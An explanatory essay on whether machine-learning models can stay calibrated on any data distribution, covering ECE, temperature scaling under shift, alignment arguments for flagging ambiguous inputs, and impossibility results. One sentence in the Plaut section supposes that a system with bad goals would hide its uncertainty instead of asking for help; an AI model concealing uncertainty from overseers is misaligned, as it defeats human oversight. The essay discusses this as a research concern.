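# Distribution-independent calibration: whether a model can reliably know when it does not know

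## What calibration is and why it is measured on a distribution

Distribution-independent calibration, if it can exist, means that a model's stated probabilities stay reliable on all kinds of cases, including kinds absent from its training data. Ordinary calibration is a weaker property. A weather forecaster has it if it rains on 60% of the days with a forecast of 60%, on 10% of the days with a forecast of 10%, and so on for every number the forecaster uses. Meteorologists first studied calibration to grade rain forecasts. Machine learning researchers adopted it because many of their models output probabilities, such as the probability that a tumour is malignant or that an answer is correct.

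A frequency can only be measured over a collection of cases, and it may change when the collection changes, even if the model stays the same. A model can therefore pass every calibration test its developers run and still assign 80% probability to answers that are mostly wrong when the questions come from a new source. The hope behind distribution-independent calibration is that a model could know when it does not know. Here, "know" means that the model outputs a low probability or declines to answer when it would be wrong, on unfamiliar cases as well as familiar ones.

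### The definition

A predictor f takes an input x, such as today's weather readings, and returns a number f(x) between 0 and 1, the probability of some event. The outcome Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The data distribution P consists of the probabilities with which the possible cases turn up, a case being an input together with its true answer. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, call f perfectly calibrated under P if, for every value v that it outputs,

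E[Y | f(X) = v] = v.

The left side is an average over all the cases to which f gives the value v. It is the share of those cases in which the event happened, and it must equal v. The cases are drawn from P, so each P sets a different condition, even though P does not appear in the formula.

Many models choose among several answers instead of forecasting one event. The event is then usually "the chosen answer is right", and f(x) is the model's confidence in that answer. If an image classifier labels ten pictures with confidence 0.7 each, it should get seven right.

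Gopalan and Hu use the choice of whether to carry an umbrella to show why calibration is useful in practice. Suppose that carrying one on a dry day is a loss of 0.1 and that walking through rain without one is a loss of 0.9. Someone who knew the true chance of rain would take the umbrella whenever that chance was at least 10%. Someone who has only a calibrated forecast should treat it as the true chance and follow the same rule, because no other rule based on the forecast alone gives a lower average loss.

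A calibrated prediction need not be the true probability for a particular input. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, proved that the calibrated predictors are exactly those that can be built by sorting the inputs into groups, in any way, and giving every input the average outcome of its group. With one group per input, f(x) is the true probability for that input. With a single group for all inputs, f(x) is the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. Two calibrated forecasters can give tomorrow a 60% and a 30% chance of rain because they have grouped the days differently.

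### Measuring the error

Real predictors miss perfect calibration by some amount. The calibration error is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, E|E[Y | f(X)] − f(X)|, where the outer average again runs over P. The usual estimate is the expected calibration error, or ECE (some authors use that name for the exact quantity too). It works on a finite sample of n predictions. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins, put each prediction into the bin that its confidence falls in, and compare the bin's average confidence with the share of its predictions that were right. Then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the sample:

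ECE = Σ (size of bin / n) × |share right − average confidence|.

Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through a toy case with nine pictures of cats, dogs and toads. The classifier's confidences are 0.51, 0.58, 0.63, 0.64, 0.70, 0.78, 0.83, 0.85 and 0.92, and it is wrong on the pictures with 0.51, 0.63 and 0.92. With five bins the sum goes like this:

| Confidence range | Predictions | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of sample |
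|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0 | – | – | – | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0 | – | – | – | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 | 0.0100 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.6875 | 0.750 | 0.0625 | 0.0278 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 | 0.0667 |

The ECE is about 0.104, and nearly two thirds of it comes from the top bin, because one of the three confident predictions there is wrong.

The figure depends a good deal on the bins. With ten bins instead of five, the same nine predictions have an ECE of about 0.18, or about 0.24 if the prediction at exactly 0.70 goes into the bin above that edge instead of the one below. A larger sample reduces this dependence but does not remove it. Gopalan and Hu give an example with two equally common inputs, one of which always has outcome 0 and the other always 1. A predictor that gives both 50% has no calibration error. If the two forecasts change to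 49.999% and 50.001%, the exact error jumps to nearly one half, because each forecast now applies to only one input, whose outcome is always the same. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, add that for many models with continuous outputs no method can reliably estimate the exact error from finite data. A published ECE is best treated as a rough estimate that depends on the sample and the bins.

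### Calibration is not accuracy

If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. In Pavlovic's example, seven of ten pictures show cats, and a classifier that always answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 has an ECE of zero even though it hasn't learned to recognize dogs or toads.

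On a finite sample, a forecaster who always predicts 50% can have a lower measured calibration error than one who reports the true probabilities. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the events' true probabilities are all different and lie between one third and two thirds. If a forecaster reports them exactly, each reported number appears only once, so its observed frequency is 0 or 1 and the unbinned error is at least one third. Constant forecasts of 50% have an error close to zero. The paper also shows that, on every calibration measure known before its own, replacing all the forecasts with their average never raises the measured error. A low calibration error therefore means little without a measure of how well the model separates likely events from unlikely ones.

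### The same model on two distributions

Suppose a model answers questions from two groups, A and B, and gives every answer a confidence of 80%. It is right on 95% of the questions in group A and 65% of those in group B. If its developers test it on equal numbers of questions from each group, its overall accuracy is the average of the two, 80%, so it is perfectly calibrated on that distribution.

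If the same model is used where 10% of questions come from group A and 90% from group B, it answers 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 65% = 68% of them correctly. Its calibration error rises from zero to 12 percentage points, even though it still gives each question the same answer with the same 80% confidence. In general, if a is the share of questions from group A, the model is right on (65 + 30a)% of all questions, which equals 80% only when a is one half. The error reaches 15 points when all the questions come from one group, with the model overconfident on group B and underconfident on group A.

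Calibration is a property of a model and a distribution together. Medical statisticians have learned this from practice. A clinical review, *Prediction tools for the personalized management of soft-tissue sarcomas of the extremity*, states that "Neither discrimination nor calibration are intrinsic properties of a model". Discrimination is the ability to rank high-risk patients above low-risk ones. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* explains that specialist centres and regional hospitals see different patients, even under the same inclusion criteria, so risk estimates that are valid in one may be invalid in the other.

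A model that output 95% on group A and 65% on group B would be calibrated on any mixture of the two. The fragile model lost its calibration when the mixture changed because it gave the same confidence to cases with different true success rates. Even separate figures for A and B don't show how often a model is right on questions from a third group that the developers never sampled.

### Kinds of shift

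A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution on which developers trained or calibrated a model and the one on which people use it. The most studied kind is covariate shift, in which the inputs change in frequency while the right answer to each input, or its probability, stays the same. The two-group example is a covariate shift if the input reveals which group a question belongs to. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives another example, in which a classifier trained only on lung scans from before 2019 may miss the abnormalities that COVID-19 causes because its training scans contained none.

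Covariate shift does not always harm calibration. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) shows that it leaves calibration unchanged if and only if, for every stated probability, the inputs given that probability have the same average true probability under the old and new distributions. The two-group model fails this condition because it assigns 80% to every input, and their average true probability falls to 68% under the new distribution.

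Dong and colleagues give an example that passes, in which the inputs are points on a line. The old distribution is a bell curve centred slightly left of zero, and the new one is its mirror image on the right. Both the model's output and the true probability depend only on the distance from zero, so each output corresponds to the same frequency as before. The model in this illustration is badly calibrated on the old distribution (where it gives 75%, the event happens half the time) and equally badly calibrated on the new one.

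In other shifts, the correct answers for the same inputs change, which a guarantee against covariate shift alone does not cover. *An assessment of the potential miscalibration of cardiovascular disease risk predictions* describes a model of heart-disease risk in England that was well calibrated on the pre-2010 patients used to develop it but badly miscalibrated on patients from after 2010. Adding a calendar-time trend to the model removed much of the error, which suggests that the risk for patients with the same characteristics had changed over time.

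### Chance and ignorance

A forecaster may give an outcome a 50% chance because it is random, like the toss of a fair coin, or because it is already settled and the forecaster doesn't know it. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating both together, notes that someone who knew the exact probability of every answer to a question would have no epistemic uncertainty about it, even if the answer remained random.

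What looks like chance depends on the forecaster's resources. Measuring another feature of the input can make a seemingly random outcome predictable. Gopalan and Hu point out that a deterministic process may look random to a learner whose hypothesis class, the set of rules it searches for the true one, is too simple.

Textbooks usually define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data could remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) uses a small example to show that this definition must specify where the data come from. Inputs are of two types, 0 and 1. Every training case is of type 0, and its label is a fair coin flip. All inputs of type 1 share the same label, either 0 or 1, which was set by a single hidden coin flip. The training data carry no information about that hidden flip, so even after a million cases the best forecast for an input of type 1 is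 still 50%. One labelled case of type 1 would reveal the label for all of them.

The 50% forecast is calibrated for inputs of type 0 and will stay so, but for inputs of type 1 it is off by 50 points, because the true frequency is either 0 or 100%. The model gives the same forecast for both types, and no test on data like the training data would reveal the difference. A user would want some sign from the model that inputs of type 1 are unlike its training data. Engineers call recognising such inputs out-of-distribution detection.

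A model can abstain on an unfamiliar input by outputting "I don't know" instead of an answer. The idea goes back at least to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. If a model can abstain, one can require that it seldom be wrong when it answers, instead of requiring that the answers it gives with 80% confidence be right 80% of the time.

### Three guarantees under one name

A guarantee that holds "whatever the distribution" can mean any of three things, which differ in what nature or an opponent can vary and in what the learner sees.

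| Guarantee | What may vary | What the learner sees | What it promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a fixed unknown distribution | P can be anything, but must be the same in calibration and in use | Inputs with their true answers, drawn from P, before use | With high probability, a stated probability close to the observed frequency |
| For any sequence | The inputs and outcomes, in any order, even a hostile one | Each true outcome, after the forecast for it | An expected calibration error over the sequence that shrinks towards zero as the sequence grows |
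| For any test distribution | The test inputs, without limit; the rule that gives their answers stays the same | Training inputs with answers; test inputs without answers | Few errors among the answers given, and few abstentions on cases like the training data |

Statisticians who call a method distribution-free normally mean that its guarantee holds for any fixed, unknown distribution. Gupta and colleagues use the word this way. Their guarantee must hold for every P, but the calibration cases and the test case are independent draws from the same P. Many results need only a slightly weaker assumption, exchangeability, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats as the core of its subject. It requires that every ordering of the cases be equally likely, so that the test case could as well have been any of the calibration cases. In the two-group example, a distribution-free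 method would work with equal groups, a 10% and 90% split, or any other mixture, as long as the calibration and test cases came from the same mixture. Calibrating on one mixture and deploying on another breaks the assumption, so the guarantee no longer applies, even though the name "distribution-free" suggests that it would.

The guarantee for any sequence assumes no distribution. *Uncertain*, Roth's draft textbook on uncertainty estimation, sets it up as a game in which an adversary picks an input and an outcome, and the learner sees the input, makes a forecast, and then learns the outcome. The adversary can use everything that has happened so far. The learner can stay calibrated because it gets feedback. If the questions shift from group A towards group B, the learner sees that too many of the answers it forecast at 80% are wrong and can lower those forecasts. A weather service gets such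 feedback every evening, but a model gets none when nobody checks its answers.

Roth then turns to what most users would like, a guarantee for a model trained on one distribution and deployed on another without ever seeing the true answers there. Roth concludes that "this is impossible in general" and goes on to assume something about how the two distributions relate. Goldwasser and colleagues obtain a guarantee for any test distribution by giving up on probabilities and requiring only that the answers the model does give be mostly right. They need the unlabelled test inputs in advance, and their main results assume that the problem is realizable, meaning that the true rule lies in the learner's hypothesis class. Because a model that abstained on everything would make no errors, they also limit how often it may abstain on fresh cases from the training distribution. They cannot set a fixed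 limit for the test cases, since a test set may consist entirely of unfamiliar inputs on which the model may be right to abstain every time.

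## The case for a guarantee that holds on any data

The clearest demands for a guarantee on any test distribution come from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their operators intend. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues aim for guarantees that they admit may seem extreme, for instance that after some period "the system makes zero significant mistakes". Since they do not expect a learner to get everything right by itself, they want it to notice when its training data leave the answer to a new case open, and to ask a person. They call this problem inductive ambiguity identification.

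The agenda illustrates this with an old parable. The US Army builds a neural network (a program that learns by adjusting numerical weights until its outputs fit a set of examples) to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It does so well on so little data that the researchers grow suspicious. They find that every photograph of a Soviet tank was taken on a sunny day and every photograph of an American one on a cloudy day, and that the network has learned to sort pictures by brightness. The agenda also reports a similar case that the computer scientist Tom Dietterich described from his own laboratory. A classifier there learned to tell insects apart by the size of the bubbles in the microscope slides, because people had prepared the slides for different insects on different days.

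Two rules fit the tank photographs perfectly, one based on the type of tank and the other on the light. They disagree only on a Soviet tank under cloud or an American tank in sunshine, and the training set contains neither. A million more photographs of the same two kinds would not help choose between the rules. A Bayesian classifier, which keeps probabilities over many possible rules, could in principle become unsure about a cloudy Soviet tank, provided that one of its variables tracks whether light matters. Taylor and colleagues think choosing the right variables is quite difficult in practice.

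Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an article on a reference site about alignment, distinguishes this problem from the more familiar one of finding where a category ends. A learner that has settled on brightness might ask its user about random patterns of medium brightness. The user, who doesn't know what is happening, labels them all "not tanks". The learner then has a more precise threshold for the wrong concept, when it needed to notice that its training labels could have meant more than one thing.

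One commenter on the article objects that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could work out what a person would say about the cloudy tank, so the hard part is motivating the system to ask. Another replies that if a system must learn by induction what a "user" is, or what a user wants, we can't assume it has that skill at every step. The objection is stronger now because a model trained on a large share of human writing has plenty of other evidence about what a label probably means. But more background knowledge only makes ambiguous cases rarer, and the reply still applies to those that remain.

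Ordinary classifiers have no category for unfamiliar inputs. The forum post *Ambiguity Detection* explains that a two-class classifier divides the entire space of possible inputs in two, so it must assign even a photograph of a bicycle, or an image of pure static, to one of its two classes. The post proposes penalising a classifier during training for the share of the input space it assigns to known classes, which would leave most of the space marked "unknown". Nobody can measure that share directly for images, because there are too many possible images to sample.

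### Why a good average is not enough

Arbital's *Reliable prediction* argues that most results in statistical learning theory are too weak for high-stakes use, because test data do not always resemble training data and a single wrong prediction can cause a catastrophe.

A typical theorem of this kind guarantees that, with high probability, a trained classifier will be wrong on at most, say, 0.1% of new cases from the distribution that supplied its training data. That allows a thousand errors in a million decisions, and the theorem doesn't limit how bad they are. The errors may also cluster, so that the classifier is wrong about every member of some group that makes up 0.1% of the training distribution. If that group later makes up half of the cases, the error rate will rise to about 50% without contradicting the theorem.

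Taylor and colleagues make the same complaint about conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of plausible answers and guarantees that the set contains the true one about 95% of the time. The guarantee requires exchangeable data, and they consider 95% too low when even one error could be highly undesirable. They also point out that deploying a system can change the data. The Soviets might disguise their tanks as American ones once they learned of the classifier, much as spammers rewrite messages to get past a filter. The KWIK ("knows what it knows") framework comes closer to what Taylor and colleagues want, but only for simple sets of rules. Under KWIK, a learner answers only when all the rules still under consideration agree.

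The argument for this guarantee is about systems that can do something irreversible, and how convincing it is depends on how much harm an error would do. A spam filter that loses one message in a thousand works well, and its owner has little reason to want more than a guarantee about its average error rate.

### Shift that no training set can prevent

Plaut begins *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* by arguing that when a deployed system misbehaves, the likely cause is some difference between training and deployment, because developers presumably would not have released a system that misbehaved in training. Plaut's examples include pneumonia detectors that did worse on X-rays from hospitals other than the one that supplied their training images, and a self-driving car that hit a pedestrian partly because it could not identify someone crossing outside a crosswalk. Plaut grants that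 the argument has exceptions, such as faults present in training but too rare for anyone to find, and harm that arises only when several individually safe systems interact.

More varied training data would help, but Plaut argues that it cannot cover every situation in a sufficiently general environment, and that because the world keeps changing, a system may meet situations that were impossible when its developers trained it.

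Training also cannot teach a system to generalize correctly from its data every time. Plaut imagines a robot that learns to make coffee on a counter that holds only mugs and ingredients. In use, it finds a vase there. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and the robot's training is compatible with all three. Its developers could add vases to the training data, but the robot would then encounter some other object that the data lacked.

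The same ambiguity appeared in an agent that researchers trained to play the video game CoinRun, in which the player must get past obstacles and enemies to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, so going right earned the same reward as getting the coin. The trained agent collected the coin about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and made its way quite skilfully to the right-hand wall.

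Constant human supervision could in principle catch such mistakes, but there will be too many systems for people to watch, and people may react too slowly. An AI supervisor can fail on unfamiliar cases as well. Plaut therefore recommends accepting that shift will happen, training systems to detect it, and having them ask for help when they do. Until help arrives, they should do nothing or fall back on some action known to be safe. (Plaut and colleagues have also proved guarantees for algorithms that ask for help.)

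The two halves of this argument are not equally strong. The vase example holds as a matter of logic, because if two rules fit all the data and disagree about a new case, no learner can tell from the data alone which is right. The claim that shift is inevitable is an empirical one about open-ended settings, and a machine that sorts identical bottles in a closed factory might go years without meeting an exception. Another worry is that a system with bad goals would hide its uncertainty instead of asking. Plaut accepts this and presents the approach as part of training, not as a way to catch a deceptive system after release. During training, designers would make the system unsure of its true objective so that asking has some value to it.

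### Temperature scaling, step by step

A guarantee that holds on any data is pressing because ordinary calibration does not always carry over to new data. Temperature scaling, the most widely used method for calibrating a trained neural network, adjusts the last step of a classifier's computation. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for calibration.

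For each possible answer k, the classifier first computes a score z_k, known as a logit, which can be any number. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before that happens:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

With T = 1, the probabilities don't change. A larger T brings them closer together, and as T grows to infinity, the probability of each of the K answers approaches 1/K. The answer with the highest logit keeps the highest probability at any T, so the classifier's accuracy does not change.

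Developers choose T using labelled cases held out from training. For each candidate T, they calculate the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −log(probability given to the right answer), and they keep the T that makes it smallest. The search takes a fraction of a second.

A classifier with two possible answers might always give a logit of 4 to the answer it picks and 0 to the other. With T = 1, its confidence is e⁴/(e⁴ + 1), or 98%. If it is right on only 88% of the held-out cases, the fitting procedure returns T = 2, which calibrates it on those data because e²/(e² + 1) is 88%. If it then classifies foggy pictures with the same logits and gets 62% of them right, its confidence is still 88%. A temperature of 8 would calibrate it on the foggy pictures, but no one could have worked that out from the held-out cases.

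A better choice of T would not help on a mixture of clear and foggy pictures either. The logits are the same for both, so any T gives both the same confidence, and the classifier is as fragile as the model that gave 80% to both groups A and B. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about degraded images, makes the general point that temperature scaling redistributes probability but cannot create a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones where none exists.

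Even a different standard for the right answer can change the best temperature substantially. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) fitted one temperature to single "correct" labels and another to the spread of answers human annotators gave. Across nine combinations of model and data set, the second temperature was 1.26 to 3.48 times the first. Dogah used different error measures to fit the two temperatures, which may explain some of the difference.

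### How well it works, and where it stops working

Temperature scaling works well on data like the held-out cases. Guo and colleagues tested it on image and document classifiers, under the explicit assumption that training, held-out and test cases come from the same distribution. They had noticed that newer networks were more accurate than older ones but also more overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, a five-layer network of a 1990s design had an ECE of 4.85%, while a modern 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53%. Temperature scaling cut the modern network's ECE to 1.26%. For a 152-layer network on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, the ECE fell from 5.48% to 1.86%. The only data set on which the method did not help was a set of news articles where the ECE was already below 1%.

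Two years later, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested what happens when the distribution changes, in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained classifiers on ordinary images from ImageNet and from CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, then tested them on copies damaged in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, at five levels of intensity. They also tested a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, replacing a growing share of its input features with random values. The methods they compared included temperature scaling and deep ensembles, which average the predictions of ten networks trained separately from different random starting weights.

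The ECE varied a great deal across the damaged test sets. The table gives the lower and upper quartiles.

| Data | Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No correction | 5.7% | 12.7% | 28.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Temperature scaling | 2.2% | 4.9% | 18.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble | 3.1% | 3.7% | 11.0% |
| ImageNet | No correction | 5.7% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| ImageNet | Temperature scaling | 3.1% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
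| ImageNet | Ensemble | 2.2% | 3.2% | 5.3% |
| Advertisements | No correction | 4.1% | 9.7% | 13.5% |
| Advertisements | Temperature scaling | 5.5% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
| Advertisements | Ensemble | 4.4% | 10.0% | 14.1% |

On images, a temperature fitted to clean data was still better than no correction, presumably because the networks were overconfident on both clean and damaged images, so any reduction in confidence helped. But the correction was far from enough, and the calibration error grew with the severity of the damage. On the advertisements, it made calibration worse. Ensembles did best on images but had no such advantage on the advertisements. Ovadia and colleagues conclude that better calibration on ordinary test data does not usually mean better calibration under shift.

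They also tested inputs that had no right answer among the classes the classifier had learned. When a classifier had learned only handwritten digits, most methods gave high confidence to images from an unrelated data set. In another test, classifiers trained on DNA from ten classes of bacteria received a mixture of sequences that included sixty unknown classes. Even the best method was right on fewer than 65% of the sequences to which it gave a confidence of 90% or more.

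### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer networks have the same trouble. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) reports tests of a vision transformer on ImageNet pictures with 15 kinds of damage at five levels of severity. From the mildest level to the most severe, a single network's ECE rose from 4% to 10%. Its average negative log-likelihood rose at each level, from 1.04 to 3.19, so the typical probability it assigned to the right answer (the geometric mean) fell from about 35% to 4%. Lower accuracy accounts for some of that fall. A deep ensemble kept its ECE at about 1–2%, so a good method exists for this family of shifts.

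It did not carry over to satellite images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of numbers), each with a small classifier trained on top. They then added simulated cloud and other disturbances to the test images. The results below come from the two data sets where every encoder received the same colour images.

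| Encoders first trained on | ECE on clean images | ECE at cloud severity 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite or aerial images | 2.3% | 44% |
| Ordinary photographs | 2.4% | 25% |

The difference between the two groups was not visible on clean images, and the encoders built for the job did worse. Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles could counteract the damage from cloud, which satellites often encounter. The ensembles may have helped less here than on ImageNet because the researchers left the encoders unchanged and varied only what came after them. A third method, based on Gaussian processes, roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images. Lehmann and colleagues also let the models abstain whenever their confidence was low. At the highest cloud severity, the models still answered almost everything, although they were right only 15% of the time.

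Test-time adaptation, which continues to adjust a network on unlabelled test images, does not guarantee good calibration on those images. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) measured the calibration of one popular version on damaged CIFAR-10 images, analysing right and wrong predictions separately so that falling accuracy could not explain the result. In both groups, calibration error rose with the severity of the damage.

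Another approach gives each prediction its own temperature. In *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026) set it to T(x) = a(1 − q(x)) + b, where q(x) is the share of calibration cases whose confidence was no higher than the new prediction's, and a and b are positive numbers fitted to the calibration data. They report better calibration under shift than earlier methods, and argue that the correction should carry over as long as the shift roughly preserves the order of the confidences. That condition fails in exactly the cases that worry Taylor and Plaut. If the network is wrong about a strange input but more confident than it was on any calibration case, q(x) = 1 and the prediction gets the lowest available temperature, b.

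Part of the problem may arise during training. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang et al., 2026) followed a network through 200 passes over the CIFAR-10 training data. Its ECE was lowest at around the 60th pass and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. By the end, the network was nearly as confident about images it had been unsure of early on as it was about the rest. Using the early network as a reference for later training cut the final ECE on ordinary test images from 3.36% to 0.54%. On damaged images, it gave a lower ECE than most competing methods at every level of damage. Calibration can therefore be improved, but these gains were measured on particular sets of damaged images and are not guaranteed on others.

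### What exactly the demand is

Suppose that a system learns from labelled cases that come from a distribution P. Afterwards it may receive any input at all, and it must respond with an answer or with "I don't know". The demand has three parts:

- **Few confident errors on any input.** For every input x, the probability that the system answers x and is wrong is at most some small number ε. This probability covers the luck of the draw in the training data and any chance in the true answer.
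- **No blanket abstention.** On fresh cases from P, the system abstains with probability at most δ, another small number.
- **No advance notice.** The system must meet both conditions without any information about the test distribution.

The error bound has to hold for each input separately, because a test distribution could consist of a single repeated input. The limit on abstention applies only to cases like the training data, so the coffee robot may stop at every vase but not at every mug. Taylor and colleagues would like ε to reach zero for significant mistakes after a period of asking questions. The guarantee of Goldwasser and colleagues meets only part of the third condition, since their learner sees the test inputs, without answers, before it responds.

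These conditions require a warning, not a stated probability. A warning is all the tank classifier or the coffee robot needs to give. The robot can stop and ask without knowing whether the chance that its owner wants the vase is 3% or 30%. Arbital requires somewhat more, since the system must also make accurate predictions (which may be probabilities) wherever it can and flag every other case.

Full distribution-independent calibration requires probabilities that stay reliable on any test data, and some decisions, such as whether to carry an umbrella, depend on them. Probabilities can also distinguish two situations that a bare warning can't. A system that can only answer or abstain has to abstain when asked to call a fair coin, just as it would on a question it knows nothing about, but a calibrated forecaster can correctly give heads a 50% chance.

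## The case that calibration cannot be separated from a distribution

Critics think calibration on all data, whatever its distribution, is impossible in principle. To find out whether 80% of a forecaster's "80% likely" claims come true, someone must first decide which claims to count and how much weight to give each one. Rain forecasts are made once a day, so the natural choice is to count each day's forecast equally. Propositions in general have no natural order or probability distribution, and the same forecaster can look excellent or terrible depending on how the propositions are listed.

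### One forecaster, two lists

Suppose a computer picks a number X between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and a forecaster knows only this about X.

One list has ten statements about the first decimal digit of X ("it is 0", "it is 1" and so on), ten about the second, and so on. The forecaster gives each statement 10%, and exactly one in ten is true, whatever X is. Statements about sets of digits test other probabilities. For example, there are 120 ways to choose three digits out of ten, which gives 120 statements like "the first digit is 0, 4 or 7". The forecaster gives each of these 30%, and exactly 36 of the 120 are true, because every digit appears in 36 of the sets. By mixing such statements, a tester can write a list on which the forecaster is certain to look perfectly calibrated at as many confidence levels as the tester likes.

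The other list runs "X is less than 0.01", "X is less than 0.02" and so on up to 0.99, and the forecaster gives these statements probabilities of 1%, 2% and so on up to 99%. If X is 0.374, every statement with a probability of 37% or less is false and the rest are true. The ECE with ten bins is about 24 percentage points, and no value of X would bring it below 20. Yet both lists are about the same number, and the forecaster used the same knowledge for both.

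The second list is in effect one question asked 99 times, but real questions can overlap in the same way. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 200 companies a 5% chance of failing next year. The figure combines a 4% chance of an economic downturn, in which 70% of them would fail, with a 96% chance of a normal year, in which 2.3% would. Even if these numbers are exactly right, the observed failure rate will not be 5%, because about five companies will fail in a normal year and about 140 in a downturn. A tester could ask for a separate forecast of the downturn, but only after realising that the companies' fates depend on it.

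Learning from the wrong list can also make forecasts worse. After seeing the results for X, the forecaster might decide to answer only 0% or 100%. That would have worked on the second list, but it would ruin the forecasts for a new random number.

A short proof shows that no forecaster can guarantee calibration under every way of listing and weighting the cases at once. A defender of distribution-independent calibration could reasonably ask for such a guarantee, because then nobody would have to choose one way.

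### Two rules and one new input

Suppose a system has learned from a set of labelled cases, and two rules, A and B, fit all of them. For a new input, x\*, the right answer is "yes" under rule A and "no" under rule B. The tank classifier was in this position when it was shown a Soviet tank on a cloudy day. Since the system's training data is the same whichever rule is true, it must give "yes" the same probability, c, in both cases.

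Now suppose that every test case is x\*.

- If rule A is true, "yes" is right every time, and the calibration error is 1 − c.
- If rule B is true, "yes" is wrong every time, and the calibration error is c.

The two errors add up to 1, so the larger is at least 1/2. A system that outputs 90% will be off by 90 points if rule B is true. Outputting 50% minimizes the worst-case error, but the system will still be off by 50 points under either rule.

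Picking c at random doesn't help, because the average errors under the two rules still add up to 1. Mixing x\* with other inputs reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If x\* makes up a share s of the test cases, switching from rule A to rule B lowers the overall frequency of "yes" by s but leaves every forecast unchanged. The errors under the two rules must then add up to at least s, so one of them is at least s/2. If one test case in five is x\*, the system cannot guarantee an error below 10 percentage points.

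A Bayesian might defend the 50% forecast, but the defence needs a probability for each rule, so it replaces a distribution over inputs with a distribution over rules. If rules A and B are equally likely to be true, then "yes" is right in half of the possible worlds, as the forecast implies. But this average is taken over worlds, and the system will be used in only one of them.

### Calibration at every single input

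If the test distribution consists of a single repeated input x, the definition of calibration reduces to

E[Y | X = x] = f(x).

The left side is the true probability of the event at x. A forecaster calibrated on every test distribution must therefore output the true probability at every input. Most factual questions have a settled answer, so that probability is 0 or 1, and on those questions the forecaster must always be certain and right.

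*Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (Zhao, Ma and Ermon, 2020) reaches the same conclusion for forecasts of continuous quantities, such as tomorrow's temperature. It also proves that when no input repeats exactly, no test on a finite data set can verify that a forecaster has succeeded.

The reason is easier to see with yes-or-no outcomes. In one world, every input has a 70% chance of "yes". In another, each input has a fixed answer, and that answer is "yes" for a random 70% of inputs. If no input appears twice, data from the two worlds look exactly alike. A forecaster who always says 70% gives the true probability for every input in the first world, but in the second is off by 30 points when the answer is "yes" and by 70 points when it is "no".

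Zhao and colleagues consider two ways around this problem. One is to make an assumption about the world, such as that similar inputs have similar outcomes. They note that such assumptions are usually hard to check and become less useful as inputs gain more features.

The other approach is to let the forecaster use chance. For a continuous quantity, Zhao and colleagues require, among other things, that the outcome fall below the stated median half the time at every input. A temperature forecaster can achieve that by tossing a coin each day and announcing a median of either 1,000 °C or −1,000 °C. Since this forecast is useless, they also train their forecasters to keep predictions close to the truth. In a simulation of a bank whose customers exploit its mistakes, the resulting model lost less money than one trained in the ordinary way. But in practice they aim for a small error on most inputs,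 and "most" again refers to the distribution that supplies the inputs.

### The reference class problem

"The true probability at x" may itself be ambiguous. Suppose 1,000 people are watching a rodeo and only 20 of them paid to get in. The crowd includes ten former Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout there. The chance that he paid is 2% if we go by the whole crowd, 90% if we go by the Scouts and 67% if we go by the Canadians. We have no data on other Canadian former Scouts, and the figures don't determine which group to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. John Venn discussed it in 1866, and Alan Hájek took it up again in 2007. The rodeo example adapts a puzzle that L. Jonathan Cohen published in 1977.

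The problem also applies to machine learning models, because training is in effect an automatic search for useful groups. Gupta and colleagues proved that a calibrated predictor gives every input the average outcome of some group, and many different groupings would make a predictor calibrated.

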